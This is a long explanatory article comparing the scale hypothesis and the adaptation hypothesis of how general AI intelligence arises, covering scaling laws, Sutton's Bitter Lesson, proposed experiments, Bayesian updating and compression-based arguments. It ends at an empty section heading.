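# Does general intelligence come from scale or from selection and adaptation?

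## The two hypotheses and what divides them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about how to build one, and much of the disagreement is between two hypotheses. The scale hypothesis is that training large networks with enough data and computation is sufficient to produce general intelligence. The adaptation hypothesis is that general intelligence comes from selection, learning from one's own experience, or both, and that scale alone is not enough.

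### How networks train and how species evolve

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, weighs them, adds them up and passes on a result. The network's parameters are the adjustable numbers that set the strength of the connections between units. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model that set off much of this debate, has 175 billion parameters.

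Training starts from random parameters. The network makes predictions about a batch of data, and a formula turns the errors into a single number, the loss, which is lower when the predictions are better. Calculus then gives the direction in which a small change to each parameter would reduce the loss. In this method, called gradient descent, the training program makes all those small changes and repeats the process with the next batch. Researchers count the total arithmetic, or training compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP).

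A language model's training begins with its largest phase, pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge body of mostly human-made text. In the next phase, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task, a person or a program assigns a reward, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Many of these tasks are currently coding problems and mathematical proofs that software can mark, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer. The developers then freeze the model's parameters. After release, the model can still pick up a new task from its prompt, which is called in-context learning.

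Natural selection occurs when the members of a population differ, offspring resemble their parents because they inherit copies of their genes, and some variants leave more surviving offspring than others. Suppose that mice live on dark rock, where owls spot the pale ones more easily. Dark mice leave more young, the young are mostly dark, and after enough generations the population is mostly dark too. New variants arise by mutation, which is random with respect to what the mice need. An evolutionary algorithm repeats the same process in software. It copies the candidates with variation, scores them and keeps the best for the next round.

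Both processes are a kind of search, but gradient descent uses far more information. It computes a direction for each of billions of parameters at every step, while selection depends on little more than a count of each individual's surviving offspring. Their products also differ. What an animal learns in its lifetime does not enter its genes, so its offspring inherit the ability to learn and some ready-made skills (a foal can run within hours of birth), but none of its memories.

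### The scale hypothesis

The best-known statement of the scale hypothesis is *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which the pseudonymous essayist Gwern wrote in 2020, just after GPT-3 appeared. GPT-3 was over a hundred times the size of GPT-2. Many people, Gwern included, had expected the returns to size to shrink by then, but they did not. GPT-3 could translate or unscramble anagrams after seeing a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to learn that way. Gwern concluded that intelligence is simple units and simple learning algorithms applied to diverse experience at a very large scale. In the strong form of the hypothesis, researchers need only find an architecture that scales and train ever larger networks, and sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data.

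Gwern explains why predicting text should lead to intelligence by describing what a model learns as its loss falls. The loss is measured in bits per character, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions still needed to pin down the next character. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits. A model that has learned the frequencies of letters and spaces gets to about 5, and one that can spell gets to 3 or 4. Learning associations between words brings the loss below 3, and at about 2 the model's sentences begin to make sense. People score about 0.7.

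The remaining gap is numerically small, but Gwern argues that closing it requires nearly everything people call understanding. A model must predict that ice cream in a freezer will freeze, and that a character who has died stays dead ten sentences later. Always getting "he" and "she" right improves the average by less than 0.02 bits. Gwern also argues that memorization is not enough, because no lookup table of reasonable size holds all the sums on the internet, so with enough data the most efficient way to predict sums is to add.

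Gwern had never found this argument convincing on its own and compared it to a magic trick, which seems right. The argument shows that a model with a low enough loss would have to be intelligent, but not that training can reach that loss. Doing so might take more text than exists, absurdly large models, or an architecture that nobody has invented. GPT-3 shifted Gwern's view because it was evidence on this practical question, which most of the dispute is still about.

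### The adaptation hypothesis

The adaptation hypothesis has two strands that people often confuse. The selection strand attributes general intelligence to search over populations of variants, as in biological evolution. Its standard proposal in AI is *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019), which calls for algorithms that learn how to produce general AI. Such an algorithm would search for network architectures and learning rules, and would generate the environments in which learning takes place. Clune cites evolution as a precedent because it is a simple process that produced human intelligence. This precedent shows that the approach is possible, but not that it is practical on computers or that nothing else would work.

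The lifetime strand attributes general intelligence to an individual's continued learning from its own experience. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that imitating human data is enough for broad competence but probably cannot produce superhuman ability in many important fields on its own. They want agents that learn over months or years without a reset, act on the world directly, and are rewarded for measured consequences. For example, a health assistant might learn from its user's resting heart rate and sleep, whereas present systems mostly learn from an expert's opinion of the advice. Expert opinion limits performance because an expert who judges advice before seeing its results cannot reward a strategy whose merits they fail to see.

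Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error, using a proof checker to test them. This is good evidence that a system can learn more from experience than from human data when a program can verify the answer. Most real-world tasks have no such checker, and the proposal to use measures like heart rates and exam results is an attempt to find substitutes.

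Sutton has a more fundamental objection to language models than a shortage of data. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that they predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. He also said that they have no goal in the world and do not change when events contradict their predictions. Gwern's freezer example complicates the first point, because a model must capture something about what happens to ice cream to predict what people write about it.

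The evidence on whether text prediction produces a model of the world is mixed, according to the newsletter Transformer. In 2022, researchers trained a small language model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello and found that its internal activity represented the board. Another team trained models that gave almost flawless driving directions for New York, but found that their internal map was full of impossible routes. Sutton's point about correction holds in either case, because a model with frozen parameters does not revise them when events contradict its predictions.

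### Three questions in one

The dispute mixes three questions: where human intelligence came from, what intelligence is, and which route will reach AGI. Answering one does not settle the others.

Hardly anyone on either side denies that natural selection produced the human brain. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, accepts this. According to the blogger thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Patel argued that evolution compresses everything into about 3 gigabytes of DNA, so it provides a way of finding knowledge more than knowledge itself. Karpathy agreed that the compression is miraculous and that it includes learning algorithms. But he wants to build useful things rather than animals, and engineers know how to do pretraining. In a post that MarketNews reproduces, he calls pretraining "our crappy evolution", a practical way to avoid starting from nothing.

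Definitions of intelligence also leave open how it arises. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) define intelligence in *Large Language Models and Emergence* as doing more with less. By this definition, a pocket calculator is capable but not intelligent, because it cannot carry an idea from one problem to another, whereas physicists applied the inverse-square law from gravity to electrostatics and acoustics. They consider intelligence in this sense unproven in language models. But a network that reused a few ideas across many problems would meet the definition, whether it developed that ability through gradient descent, selection or years of experience.

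Success by one route would not settle the other two questions either. In 1997 a computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by massive search. Sutton (2019) recalls in *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game objected that people do not play that way. They were right, but the computer had won without playing as people do. A very large language model could likewise reach AGI without teaching us much about how humans came to think.

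Some of the disagreement is therefore about aims. According to Physics World, Silver told an audience in Heidelberg that giving machines existing human knowledge does not answer the deepest question for AI, which is how it can learn for itself. An engineer who only wants AGI soon could agree with him and still continue pretraining.

### Sufficient, necessary or merely faster

Each hypothesis also comes in several strengths.

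| Strength | Claim about scale | Claim about adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | A large enough network of a known kind, with data to match, becomes AGI | Selection or reward in a rich enough environment produces AGI |
| Necessary | There is no AGI without very large computation | There is no AGI without selection or learning from experience |
| Fastest | Scaling gets there before the alternatives | Evolved or experience-driven systems get there first |
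| Helpful | More computation improves most methods | More adaptation improves most systems |

Most of these claims can be true together. AGI may well require both enormous computation and learning from experience. The contradiction is between the claim that scale is sufficient and the claim that adaptation is necessary, so an argument that addresses neither claim does little to decide between the hypotheses.

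Few researchers hold either hypothesis in pure form. Gwern contrasts the strong scale hypothesis with a weak one, in which researchers have to find the right algorithms for AGI piece by piece, and each piece then has to scale. Gwern attributes this weak version to DeepMind as of 2020. Even Gwern's own 2020 forecast was for an agent that has a large pretrained model as its backbone and learns and plans by RL across thousands of tasks. On the other side, Silver and Sutton cite an argument that a single reward, pursued well enough in a complex environment, may be sufficient for broad intelligence. But they also write that today's technology, with suitable algorithms, is already a strong enough foundation. Clune thinks his approach may be the fastest, but that hand-built AI could equally come first and that both deserve work regardless.

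With slightly flexible definitions, either camp can claim today's systems as its own, because reinforcement learning (RL) on top of a pretrained model looks like both adaptation and more scale. It works by trial and error, as adaptation does. But it also takes place before release, on tasks the developers choose, and they can increase it like any other input. Silver and Sutton define RL loosely enough to include a model that adjusts within its prompt to feedback from its environment. In the interview with Patel, Sutton says more strictly that the lessons should go into the network's weights during ordinary use.

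### Two readings of "The Bitter Lesson"

Advocates of scale quote Sutton's 2019 essay more than any other text, though Sutton himself thinks language models are the wrong route. The essay reviews seventy years of AI research and finds one pattern. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, the program improves for a while, and then a general method using far more computation overtakes it. This happened in chess, in Go some twenty years later, in speech recognition and in computer vision. Sutton expects two methods, search and learning, to keep improving with more computation.

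Gwern mentions the Bitter Lesson and the scaling hypothesis close together, and they fit naturally because a language model has no grammar rules written into it, only a simple architecture and a vast amount of computing. Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", told Patel that language models do use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge through text. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

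The essay gives some support to both hypotheses. It criticises components that researchers wrote by hand, such as edge detectors and models of the vocal tract, and praises speech recognisers that learned from huge sets of human data. But it ends by calling for agents that can discover as people do, rather than agents that merely contain what people have discovered, which is close to Sutton's present complaint.

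Patel asked why researchers shouldn't start from a language model and add experience afterwards. Sutton conceded that nothing rules this out in principle, but said that in practice, researchers who begin with human knowledge get locked into it and lose to more scalable methods. This is weak support for calling the whole approach a dead end, because he was speculating about why researchers get locked in, and he said elsewhere in the conversation that the lesson was an observation about one period of history that need not hold for the next.

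Trask objects in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson* that by starting from nothing, Sutton is in effect proposing to re-run evolution and throw away what nature and culture have already worked out. Sutton has a partial answer, since every later copy of a digital mind can start from what the first one learned about the world, but the first would still have to learn it from nothing. The programmer George Hotz, writing as geohot (2024), takes Sutton's essay in the direction that Trask fears. He argues that evolution is itself a search, so there is no reason to hard-code what is in human DNA when one could evolve it. Proponents of selection can therefore cite the essay too, though the search that Sutton describes there is mostly a search through moves in a game.

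Other critics of scale mainly want a different architecture, rather than selection or a lifetime of experience. According to Transformer, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, would have models predict compressed, abstract states of the world instead of words and pixels. He would add a second system that acts and learns from the consequences, which makes him partly an ally of the lifetime strand. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who is not obviously an ally of that strand, thinks language models can only recombine what they have stored. He wants to join them to explicit symbolic procedures that manipulate a changing graph of concepts.

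*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026), a self-published monograph, uses "adaptation" in a third sense, to mean a system changing its own structure, and objects that networks cannot do this. A transformer (the standard architecture of language models) remains a transformer even when a problem suits a decision tree. This is true, but as an objection to scale it would also rule out general intelligence in humans, whose brains do not turn into decision trees either.

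## What each hypothesis predicts and how to tell them apart

Advocates of scale make one precise prediction, that a model's loss falls along a scaling law as training compute increases. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to existing models, that gives the loss from a model's size, data and compute. It is usually a power law, loss = a × C^k, where C is the compute and a and k are fitted constants. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) reports values of k between −0.07 and −0.35, which means that ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 15% to 55%.

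Anyone can check this prediction, but Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call it uninteresting on its own, because people care about what a model can do. They argue that the stronger claim, that new abilities emerge as the loss falls, is unfalsifiable because its proponents don't say which abilities will emerge or when. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly distinguishes whether scaling laws will keep delivering gains from whether those gains will be enough for general intelligence. The loss could keep falling as predicted for another decade, and we still wouldn't know from that whether it leads to AGI.

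A useful test needs an observation that is more likely under one hypothesis than the other. The table lists six such observations for comparing the claim that scale is sufficient with the claim that adaptation is necessary.

| Observation | If scale is sufficient | If adaptation is necessary | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on unfamiliar tasks as models grow and the method stays fixed | Rise to the human level | Level off below it | Train one family of models at several sizes, then write the tasks |
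| Sample efficiency (how little experience a learner needs) as models grow | Approaches that of people | Stays far below it | Fix the data at what a child hears and increase only the parameters |
| Parameters after deployment | Can stay fixed, given a long enough prompt | Must keep changing | Give frozen and updating systems the same new job for months |
| Generality without human data | Possible through prediction alone, with enough varied data | Possible only through action and feedback, or selection | Train a predictor and an agent on the same simulated world |
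| Evolutionary search at equal compute | Finds nothing important that gradient training misses | Finds designs or learning rules that gradient training misses | Give both the same total budget, failed candidates included |
| Differences in animal cognition | Follow neuron number | Follow ecological pressure | Compare species that match on one and differ on the other |

### Designing the experiments

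The test on unfamiliar tasks bears most directly on whether scale is sufficient. A laboratory would train perhaps five models across a thousandfold range of compute, with the same architecture, data mix and training procedure. Outsiders would write the tasks only after training had finished, and people would attempt them too. Both camps expect some improvement with size, so each would have to record a prediction of the largest model's score after seeing only the smaller models' scores.

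The scoring rule also matters, because counting only whole answers can make steady improvement look like a sudden new ability. A model that gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time gets the whole answer right about 3% of the time. At 95% per digit, it gets 77% of whole answers right. This effect is one reason Rushing and Gomez-Lavin want researchers to use several metrics.

It is not yet clear how well anyone can forecast task scores. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) bases its conclusion on pooled existing data. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) is more encouraging. It trained a network to extrapolate a model's accuracy from its earlier scores and losses, and across 66 tasks the forecasts missed by about 2 percentage points on average, against 3.3 for a standard fitted curve. Advocates of scale could therefore predict specific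 scores in advance, though the error on an important task could be much larger than the average.

Gwern's *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting* offers a scale-based explanation of why people need so little data to learn. Brains may be extremely overparameterized, with far more adjustable connections than their experience seems to require, and may learn through large, noisy changes. An artificial network trained this way should perform badly until near the end of training, memorize little, and then generalize well from few examples. If it still needed far more text than a child does, this explanation would fail.

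An example in *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) could be turned into a sharper test. The essay is a debate between an invented believer and sceptic. The sceptic says that a child who learns that the sun is at the centre of the solar system immediately sees the night sky differently, whereas one copy of Copernicus's book would do little for a model that had never read any astronomy. Researchers could test this by training models of several sizes on data with no astronomy except that one book, then asking them questions that the book does not answer directly.

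Sutton's case for parameters that keep changing rests on what he and Khurram Javed, co-founders of the company Oak Lab, call the big world hypothesis. As they explain in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast interview, the world is so much more complex than any agent that no amount of advance training can cover the particular part of it that the agent will meet. A fair test would give three systems the same unfamiliar job for six months:

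- a model with frozen parameters, which relies on its prompt and its own notes;
- a copy of that model, which goes on updating its parameters by ordinary gradient descent;
- a system with an algorithm designed for continual learning, meaning learning after deployment without losing earlier knowledge.

The ordinary updater is there because the two sides disagree about it. Javed says that updating a whole model on single examples destroys what it knew before. Gwern, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, predicted in 2022 that continual learning would just happen when large models kept training. If the frozen model kept up with a human recruit, the claim that parameters must change would be wrong. If only the purpose-built algorithm kept up, Sutton and Javed would have a strong case. (Javed thinks their methods have to be in place from the start, so that system would need its own pretraining on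 the same data.)

The experimenters could also take a rule that had always held and reverse it halfway through. Javed gives the human example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and cannot walk, but learn to walk again over two or three years by watching their feet.

In the test without human data, one network would only predict recordings of a simulated world, and another would act in that world for reward. Researchers would then teach both the same human tasks and count the examples each needed. Advocates of scale could still expect the predictor to succeed. Gwern argues that even data about rivers and orbits might teach a network to reason about goals, because treating a system as if it were trying to minimize something is a useful shortcut for predicting it. If the agent became general and an equally large predictor did not, that would seriously weaken the scale hypothesis.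 If both failed, we would learn little, because the simulated world might have been too simple.

A fair comparison of evolution with gradient descent must count all the compute each method uses. If researchers evolve a thousand networks and keep one, the total includes the compute used for the other 999. Testing both methods at several compute budgets, on tasks that weren't used to pick the winner, would show whether evolution catches up or falls further behind as compute increases. In 2022, Gwern judged earlier automated searches for better architectures a waste of compute compared with enlarging a standard model. But Clune's proposal also covers learning rules and environments, which those searches mostly left unchanged.

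We learn least about AI from the animal comparison, because natural selection produced both the neurons and the behaviour. The comparison also depends on finding tasks that measure the same thing in different species. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin note that tests of theory of mind (working out what others think or want) give consistent results in great apes, and that apes would need the ability because they cooperate and compete. But the same tests may not measure anything in crows.

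### Why the results are hard to interpret

Human text already contains much of what evolution and culture have produced, and Gwern's argument for pretraining depends on this. Someone who writes that a dropped cup broke has a brain shaped by natural selection and childhood experience of dropping things. A language model can learn from the sentence without having either. So its success shows that a large network can absorb the products of selection and experience, but not that it could have succeeded without them.

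Culture adds to this inheritance. In the interview with Sutton, Patel described the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's theory that nobody could reason out every step of a skill such as hunting seals in the Arctic, from making the bait to preparing the seal safely. Groups found the steps over many generations, and the young copied their elders. A model trained on text about such skills inherits what those groups found. Sutton accepted Henrich's account, but thought cultural learning was a small addition to basic trial and error.

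Children also inherit the results of evolution, which complicates comparisons of sample efficiency. Patel's believer argues that the human genome is a tiny distillation of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, so it is unfair to count only the words a child hears. That may be right, but it is an awkward defence of the strong scale hypothesis because it means that selection gave children their head start. This problem matters less to an engineer, who can train on the text regardless of what produced it.

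Size, data, method and harness (the software that manages a model's memory, tools and attempts during a test) also tend to change together. In 2023 Google's Gemini Ultra scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-4 on standard benchmarks, despite using an estimated five times as much compute. Patel's sceptic took this as a plateau, and his believer took it as a sign that Google had not caught up with OpenAI's algorithms. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary one thing at a time. Testing every combination of two sizes, two datasets and two methods requires eight training runs, and testing each model in two harnesses gives sixteen results. This is affordable for small models but very expensive for the largest.

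A disappointing result is just as ambiguous. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (Beren, 2026) lists several conditions for scaling. The data must offer an almost continuous supply of harder and rarer patterns. The architecture must be able to represent them and pass a learning signal to most of its parameters, and the training procedure must stay stable while the loss falls. When a larger model disappoints, a defender of scale can say that one of these conditions wasn't met. It would be fair to accept that excuse only if someone then fixes the supposed fault and the improvement resumes.

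Finally, test material leaks into training data. Sutton complained to Patel that language models are a poor way to do science because they have taken in so much that we have to guess what they already knew. Keeping test questions secret only partly solves the problem. Karpathy wrote in a December 2025 review (quoted in hsu.cy, 2025) that laboratories end up building training environments close to the benchmarks. A model can then do well on questions it has never seen because it has practised the format. A good test of unfamiliar tasks therefore needs a new format as well as new questions, and it loses much of its value once developers have seen it.

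### When both sides can claim a result

Even a clean result can't distinguish the two hypotheses if supporters of both can claim it as evidence. RL is one example, and in-context learning is another. In-context learning looks like adaptation because the model adjusts to new evidence, but it also looks like a product of scale because it became much stronger when OpenAI scaled up GPT-2 to GPT-3.

Broad definitions make the two hypotheses harder to tell apart. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) presents an argument that learning is a search through possible models and planning is a search through possible futures, so more compute means more search and thus more intelligence. By that definition, an evolutionary algorithm is a form of scaling. Kriuk, on the adaptation side, calls scale an amplifier of one kind of adaptation, which makes gradient descent a form of adaptation. If both definitions were used,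 no experiment could separate the hypotheses.

There is a similar dispute about continual learning. The blog post *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* objects that a whole system can learn continually even if the language model inside it does not. A frozen model with good notes could meet that standard but not Sutton's, which requires the model's parameters to change.

Sutton's definition of generalization also needs a test. When Patel raised mathematical olympiad problems, Sutton replied that finding the solution to a problem that has only one doesn't count as generalization. When several solutions fit and a model picks one that carries over well, he credits the researchers who adjusted the model until it did. This distinction is reasonable, but without a test, it could be used to explain away any success. An experimenter could train a model on pictures in which every cow stands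 on grass, then ask it to find cows on a beach. The rules "cow" and "animal on grass" fit the training pictures equally well. The experimenter could then repeat the test with larger models, using the same pictures and training method, to see whether they learned the "cow" rule more often.

The best way to avoid arguments over definitions is to state predictions without the disputed words. For example, researchers can test whether a score keeps rising when only compute increases, or falls when they switch off parameter updates, regardless of how they define "adaptation".

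### How far one result should move the odds

People can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a result should change their minds. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the probability of the result under one hypothesis and divided by its probability under the other. For example, someone might consider only two possibilities, that scale is sufficient and that adaptation is necessary, and think them equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. A large model then reaches the human level on a new set of unfamiliar tasks. Using invented numbers, this result had a probability of 0.8 if scale is sufficient and 0.4 if adaptation is necessary. The ratio is 2, so the new odds are 2 to 1 in favour of scale, or a probability of about 67%.

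If the model had failed, the probabilities would have been 0.2 and 0.6, and the odds would have moved to 1 to 3, a 25% probability for scale.

Suppose the same model passes a second test with the same probabilities, 0.8 and 0.4. If the tests were independent under each hypothesis, the odds would double again to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. But a model that passes one test will probably pass a similar one whichever hypothesis is true, because the same training data and tricks help with both. Suppose a model that has passed the first test has a 0.95 probability of passing the second if scale is sufficient, and 0.85 if adaptation is necessary. The ratio is then only about 1.12, so the odds rise from 2 to 1 to about 2.2 to 1, a probability of 69%. Passing ten similar benchmarks can therefore provide little more evidence than passing one.

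Leaked answers weaken the evidence. If there is an even chance that the answers leaked, and a leak guarantees success, the probabilities of success rise from 0.8 and 0.4 to 0.9 and 0.7, and their ratio falls from 2 to about 1.3. Redescription is worse, because if supporters of adaptation decide afterwards that they would have expected success as strongly as supporters of scale did, both probabilities are 0.8 and the result no longer favors either hypothesis.

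### Predictions made before and after the fact

On the scale side, Gwern extrapolated in a 2020 essay that a thousand times GPT-3's compute would lower the loss from about 1.73 to 1.24 (on a different scale from the bits per character above). Gwern also guessed that models would master WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, by about 10 trillion parameters. But Gwern answered "I don't know" to the essay's question about what such models would learn, and knew of no one who had predicted quantitatively when GPT-3's new abilities would appear. The forecasts of loss preceded most of the detailed account of which abilities follow from it.

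Gwern's 2022 predictions were more specific about abilities, and Gwern later graded some of them. Gwern says research still strongly supports the prediction about continual learning, but developers have not put it into practice. Another prediction was that the largest vision models would resist adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool them. Gwern considers that unproven, partly because researchers moved to smaller models. These grades deserve some caution because Gwern also made the predictions.

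Even with a numerical forecast, it can be hard to tell which hypothesis deserves credit. In 2023, Patel put 70% on reaching AGI by 2040 through scaling, algorithmic progress and better hardware. If a new algorithm for continual learning produced AGI in 2035, both Patel and Sutton could count it as a success.

On the adaptation side, Sutton told Patel that he had been surprised by how effective neural networks were at language, so his view did not predict it. He predicts that systems that learn from experience will overtake language models, and that gradient descent by itself will not make networks generalize well. He gave no score or date for either prediction. In the later interview with Sequoia Capital, he came closer to giving a date when he said that he and Javed hoped to build far better continual deep learning in the next couple of years. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026)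 states five predictions, each with a family of benchmarks and a result that would disprove it.

Patel thinks GPT-4 overcame limits that critics of neural networks, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, had described in writing, though he calls part of this a first impression. He also says that no sceptic predicted a system could be as capable as GPT-4 by looking up stored phrases, and that sceptics gave this explanation only after it succeeded. His points count against those critics more than against the adaptation hypothesis, because a person can doubt that networks can handle grammar without believing that intelligence requires selection or lived experience.

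Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend preregistration, in which researchers file their hypotheses, designs and analyses before running an experiment. Gwern did something similar in April 2024 by hashing a summary of the proposal about overparameterized networks. A hash is a short digital fingerprint of a text, and publishing one lets an author show later that the text has not changed. For the experiments in the table, both sides would also need to file the scores they expect and agree on what counts as the same method.

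## Arguments from mathematics and definition

Some arguments for each hypothesis don't rely on experiments. The main mathematical argument for scale is that predicting text well amounts to compressing it well, and that very good compression requires a model of whatever produced the text. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the theory of language models, calls the idea that compression gives rise to intelligence a prevailing view. Supporters of adaptation can argue from definitions of intelligence that include adaptation.

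### Prediction as compression

A lossless compressor turns a file into a shorter string of bits from which a decoder can recover the file exactly. It gives likely symbols short codes and unlikely symbols long ones. If a model assigns a symbol probability p, the ideal code for it is log₂(1/p) bits long, so a symbol with probability 1/2 gets a 1-bit code and one with probability 1/8 gets a 3-bit code.

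Suppose a text continues "the cat slept". One model gives these three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/8 and 1/4, so it needs 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 bits to store them. A worse model gives them 1/4, 1/64 and 1/16, and needs 2 + 6 + 4 = 12 bits. The loss in language-model training, often called log loss, is the same sum averaged over the training text, so lowering the loss reduces the number of bits needed to store that text.

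Arithmetic coding gets very close to these ideal lengths. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, illustrate it with the string "AIXI". The encoder starts with the range from 0 to 1 and gives each possible first letter a slice as wide as its probability. A has a probability of 0.45 and takes the slice from 0 to 0.45. After an A, I has a probability of 0.6, so it takes 60% of that slice, from 0.09 to 0.36. The encoder narrows the range twice more and then writes 0101010, a binary fraction that falls only in the final slice. A decoder with the same model can retrace these steps. Better predictions leave a wider final slice, which takes fewer digits to identify.

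The step from compression to understanding depends on a different idea, Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs some data. An ordinary compressor treats a million digits of pi as random, but a short program can calculate them all. When a simple rule generated the data, the shortest program will usually contain that rule or an equivalent.

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that takes this idea to its limit. It mixes the forecasts of every possible prediction program and gives a program of L bits a weight of 2^(−L), so shorter programs count for more. To encode any data, the mixture needs at most L bits more than that program would. If a 1,000-bit program predicts a text perfectly, the mixture needs at most 1,000 bits to encode the text, however long it is. But no computer can implement this predictor, because it would have to run infinitely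 many programs, some of which never finish.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) argues that the classical theory goes wrong by ignoring the limits on real learners' computation. A pseudorandom number generator is a short program, so its output has low Kolmogorov complexity, but a learner without enough computation to work out the program cannot distinguish the output from noise. The paper proposes "epiplexity", a measure of the structure that a learner with limited computation can extract from data. Epiplexity seems the right measure for a neural network, but it leaves a gap in the argument for scale, because the best description a network can find with its limited computation may not contain the rule that produced the data, even if the shortest description does.

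### Testing the link between compression and ability

Delétang and colleagues tested whether a language model could compress data unlike its training text. They used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model trained mostly on text. In their results table, it compressed image patches to 48.0% of their original size and recorded speech to 21.0%, compared with 58.5% for PNG, an image format, and 30.3% for FLAC, an audio format. (The abstract gives 43.4% and 16.4% for Chinchilla, but the ranking is the same.) Small networks trained only on Wikipedia made the images about twice as large. Delétang and colleagues attribute the large model's success to in-context learning, since its parameters stayed fixed and it compressed better as it processed more of each sequence.

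This result suggests that training on text can produce quite general skill at prediction, but the result has not held up well for other kinds of audio. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) found that FLAC beat the same approach in all but two cases. FLAC compressed one set of bird recordings to about a sixth of its original size, while the language model compressed it to about a quarter. One exception was a set of spoken digits, which fits the earlier result on speech.

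The model's size also counts, because the decoder needs a copy of the model. Chinchilla's parameters take up about 140 gigabytes, so a 1-gigabyte file compressed with it comes to more than 14,000% of its original size once the model is included. Delétang and colleagues found that, for any fixed amount of data, there is a best model size, beyond which extra parameters take up more space than they save.

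The sender and receiver can avoid sending the network itself by training identical networks from scratch as the data arrive. They then need to share only the training program and the corrections to each prediction. Jack Rae used this idea in a 2023 talk, "Compression for AGI", which *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) summarises. He measures compression by the area under the training loss curve, which depends on how quickly the loss falls as well as on where it ends. A network that learns from less data is therefore a better compressor. People usually use the compression argument to support scale, but it is also an argument for sample efficiency, which critics of scale say language models lack.

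In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models that compress text better also score higher on benchmarks. They gave 31 public models 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics, and measured how well each model compressed recent text it was unlikely to have seen. Average scores rose almost in a straight line as bits per character fell, with a correlation of −0.93 (−1 would be a perfect line). This is more impressive than the same pattern within one family of models, because these models came from several organisations and differed in data and architecture. But the correlation was much weaker when the text did not match the skill, such as when compression of computer code was used to predict scores on common-sense questions. The researchers also left the Qwen models out of the fit for mathematics, because those models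 appeared to have trained on some of the test questions.

Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, repeated the comparison with newer coding models and found no clear correlation. They then used a broader set of coding tasks and briefly trained every model to answer in the right format. The logarithm of the score now followed a nearly straight line, with a correlation of −0.956. This means that each equal saving in bits multiplies the score by the same factor, which can't continue indefinitely because scores can't exceed 100%.

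The link between compression and benchmark scores is therefore real, though its exact shape depends on the models and the tests. It doesn't show that compression causes the ability, because more computation and better data improve both. These benchmarks also don't measure whether a model could keep learning a new job for months, which is the ability that concerns the lifetime strand.

### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

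A more direct test is to train a network on data from a known source and see whether it learns how the source works. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used Newton's laws to simulate ten million sequences of planetary orbits, then trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict where the planets would go next. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 means the predictions explain all the variation).

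They then trained the network a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. If it had learned Newton's law, this should have been easy, because the force depends only on the masses and the distance between them. But its predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that matched the predictions, they got a different, nonsensical one for each sample of solar systems. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

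A similar result held for the board game Othello. When networks that nearly always chose legal moves were trained to reconstruct the board, they often got it wrong, but the wrong board usually allowed the same next moves as the right one. The networks had learned what they needed to choose legal moves, but not much else about the board.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure with planets to some of that experiment's design choices. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. A network with a long memory then learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. When they limited its memory to the immediate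 past, it began to represent Newtonian forces.

This makes it hard to claim that networks cannot learn such laws. But it also counts against the claim that good prediction is enough to make them do so, since the ellipses predicted orbits well without any account of gravity. In related tests on simple waves, enlarging the network's internal representation of each bin soon stopped helping, while using fewer bins helped a great deal. A defender of scale could reply that planetary orbits are unusually narrow training data, and that a network trained on many kinds of physics would be more likely to learn a law it could reuse. That is plausible, but the mathematics of compression does not guarantee it.

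### Definitions that favour one side

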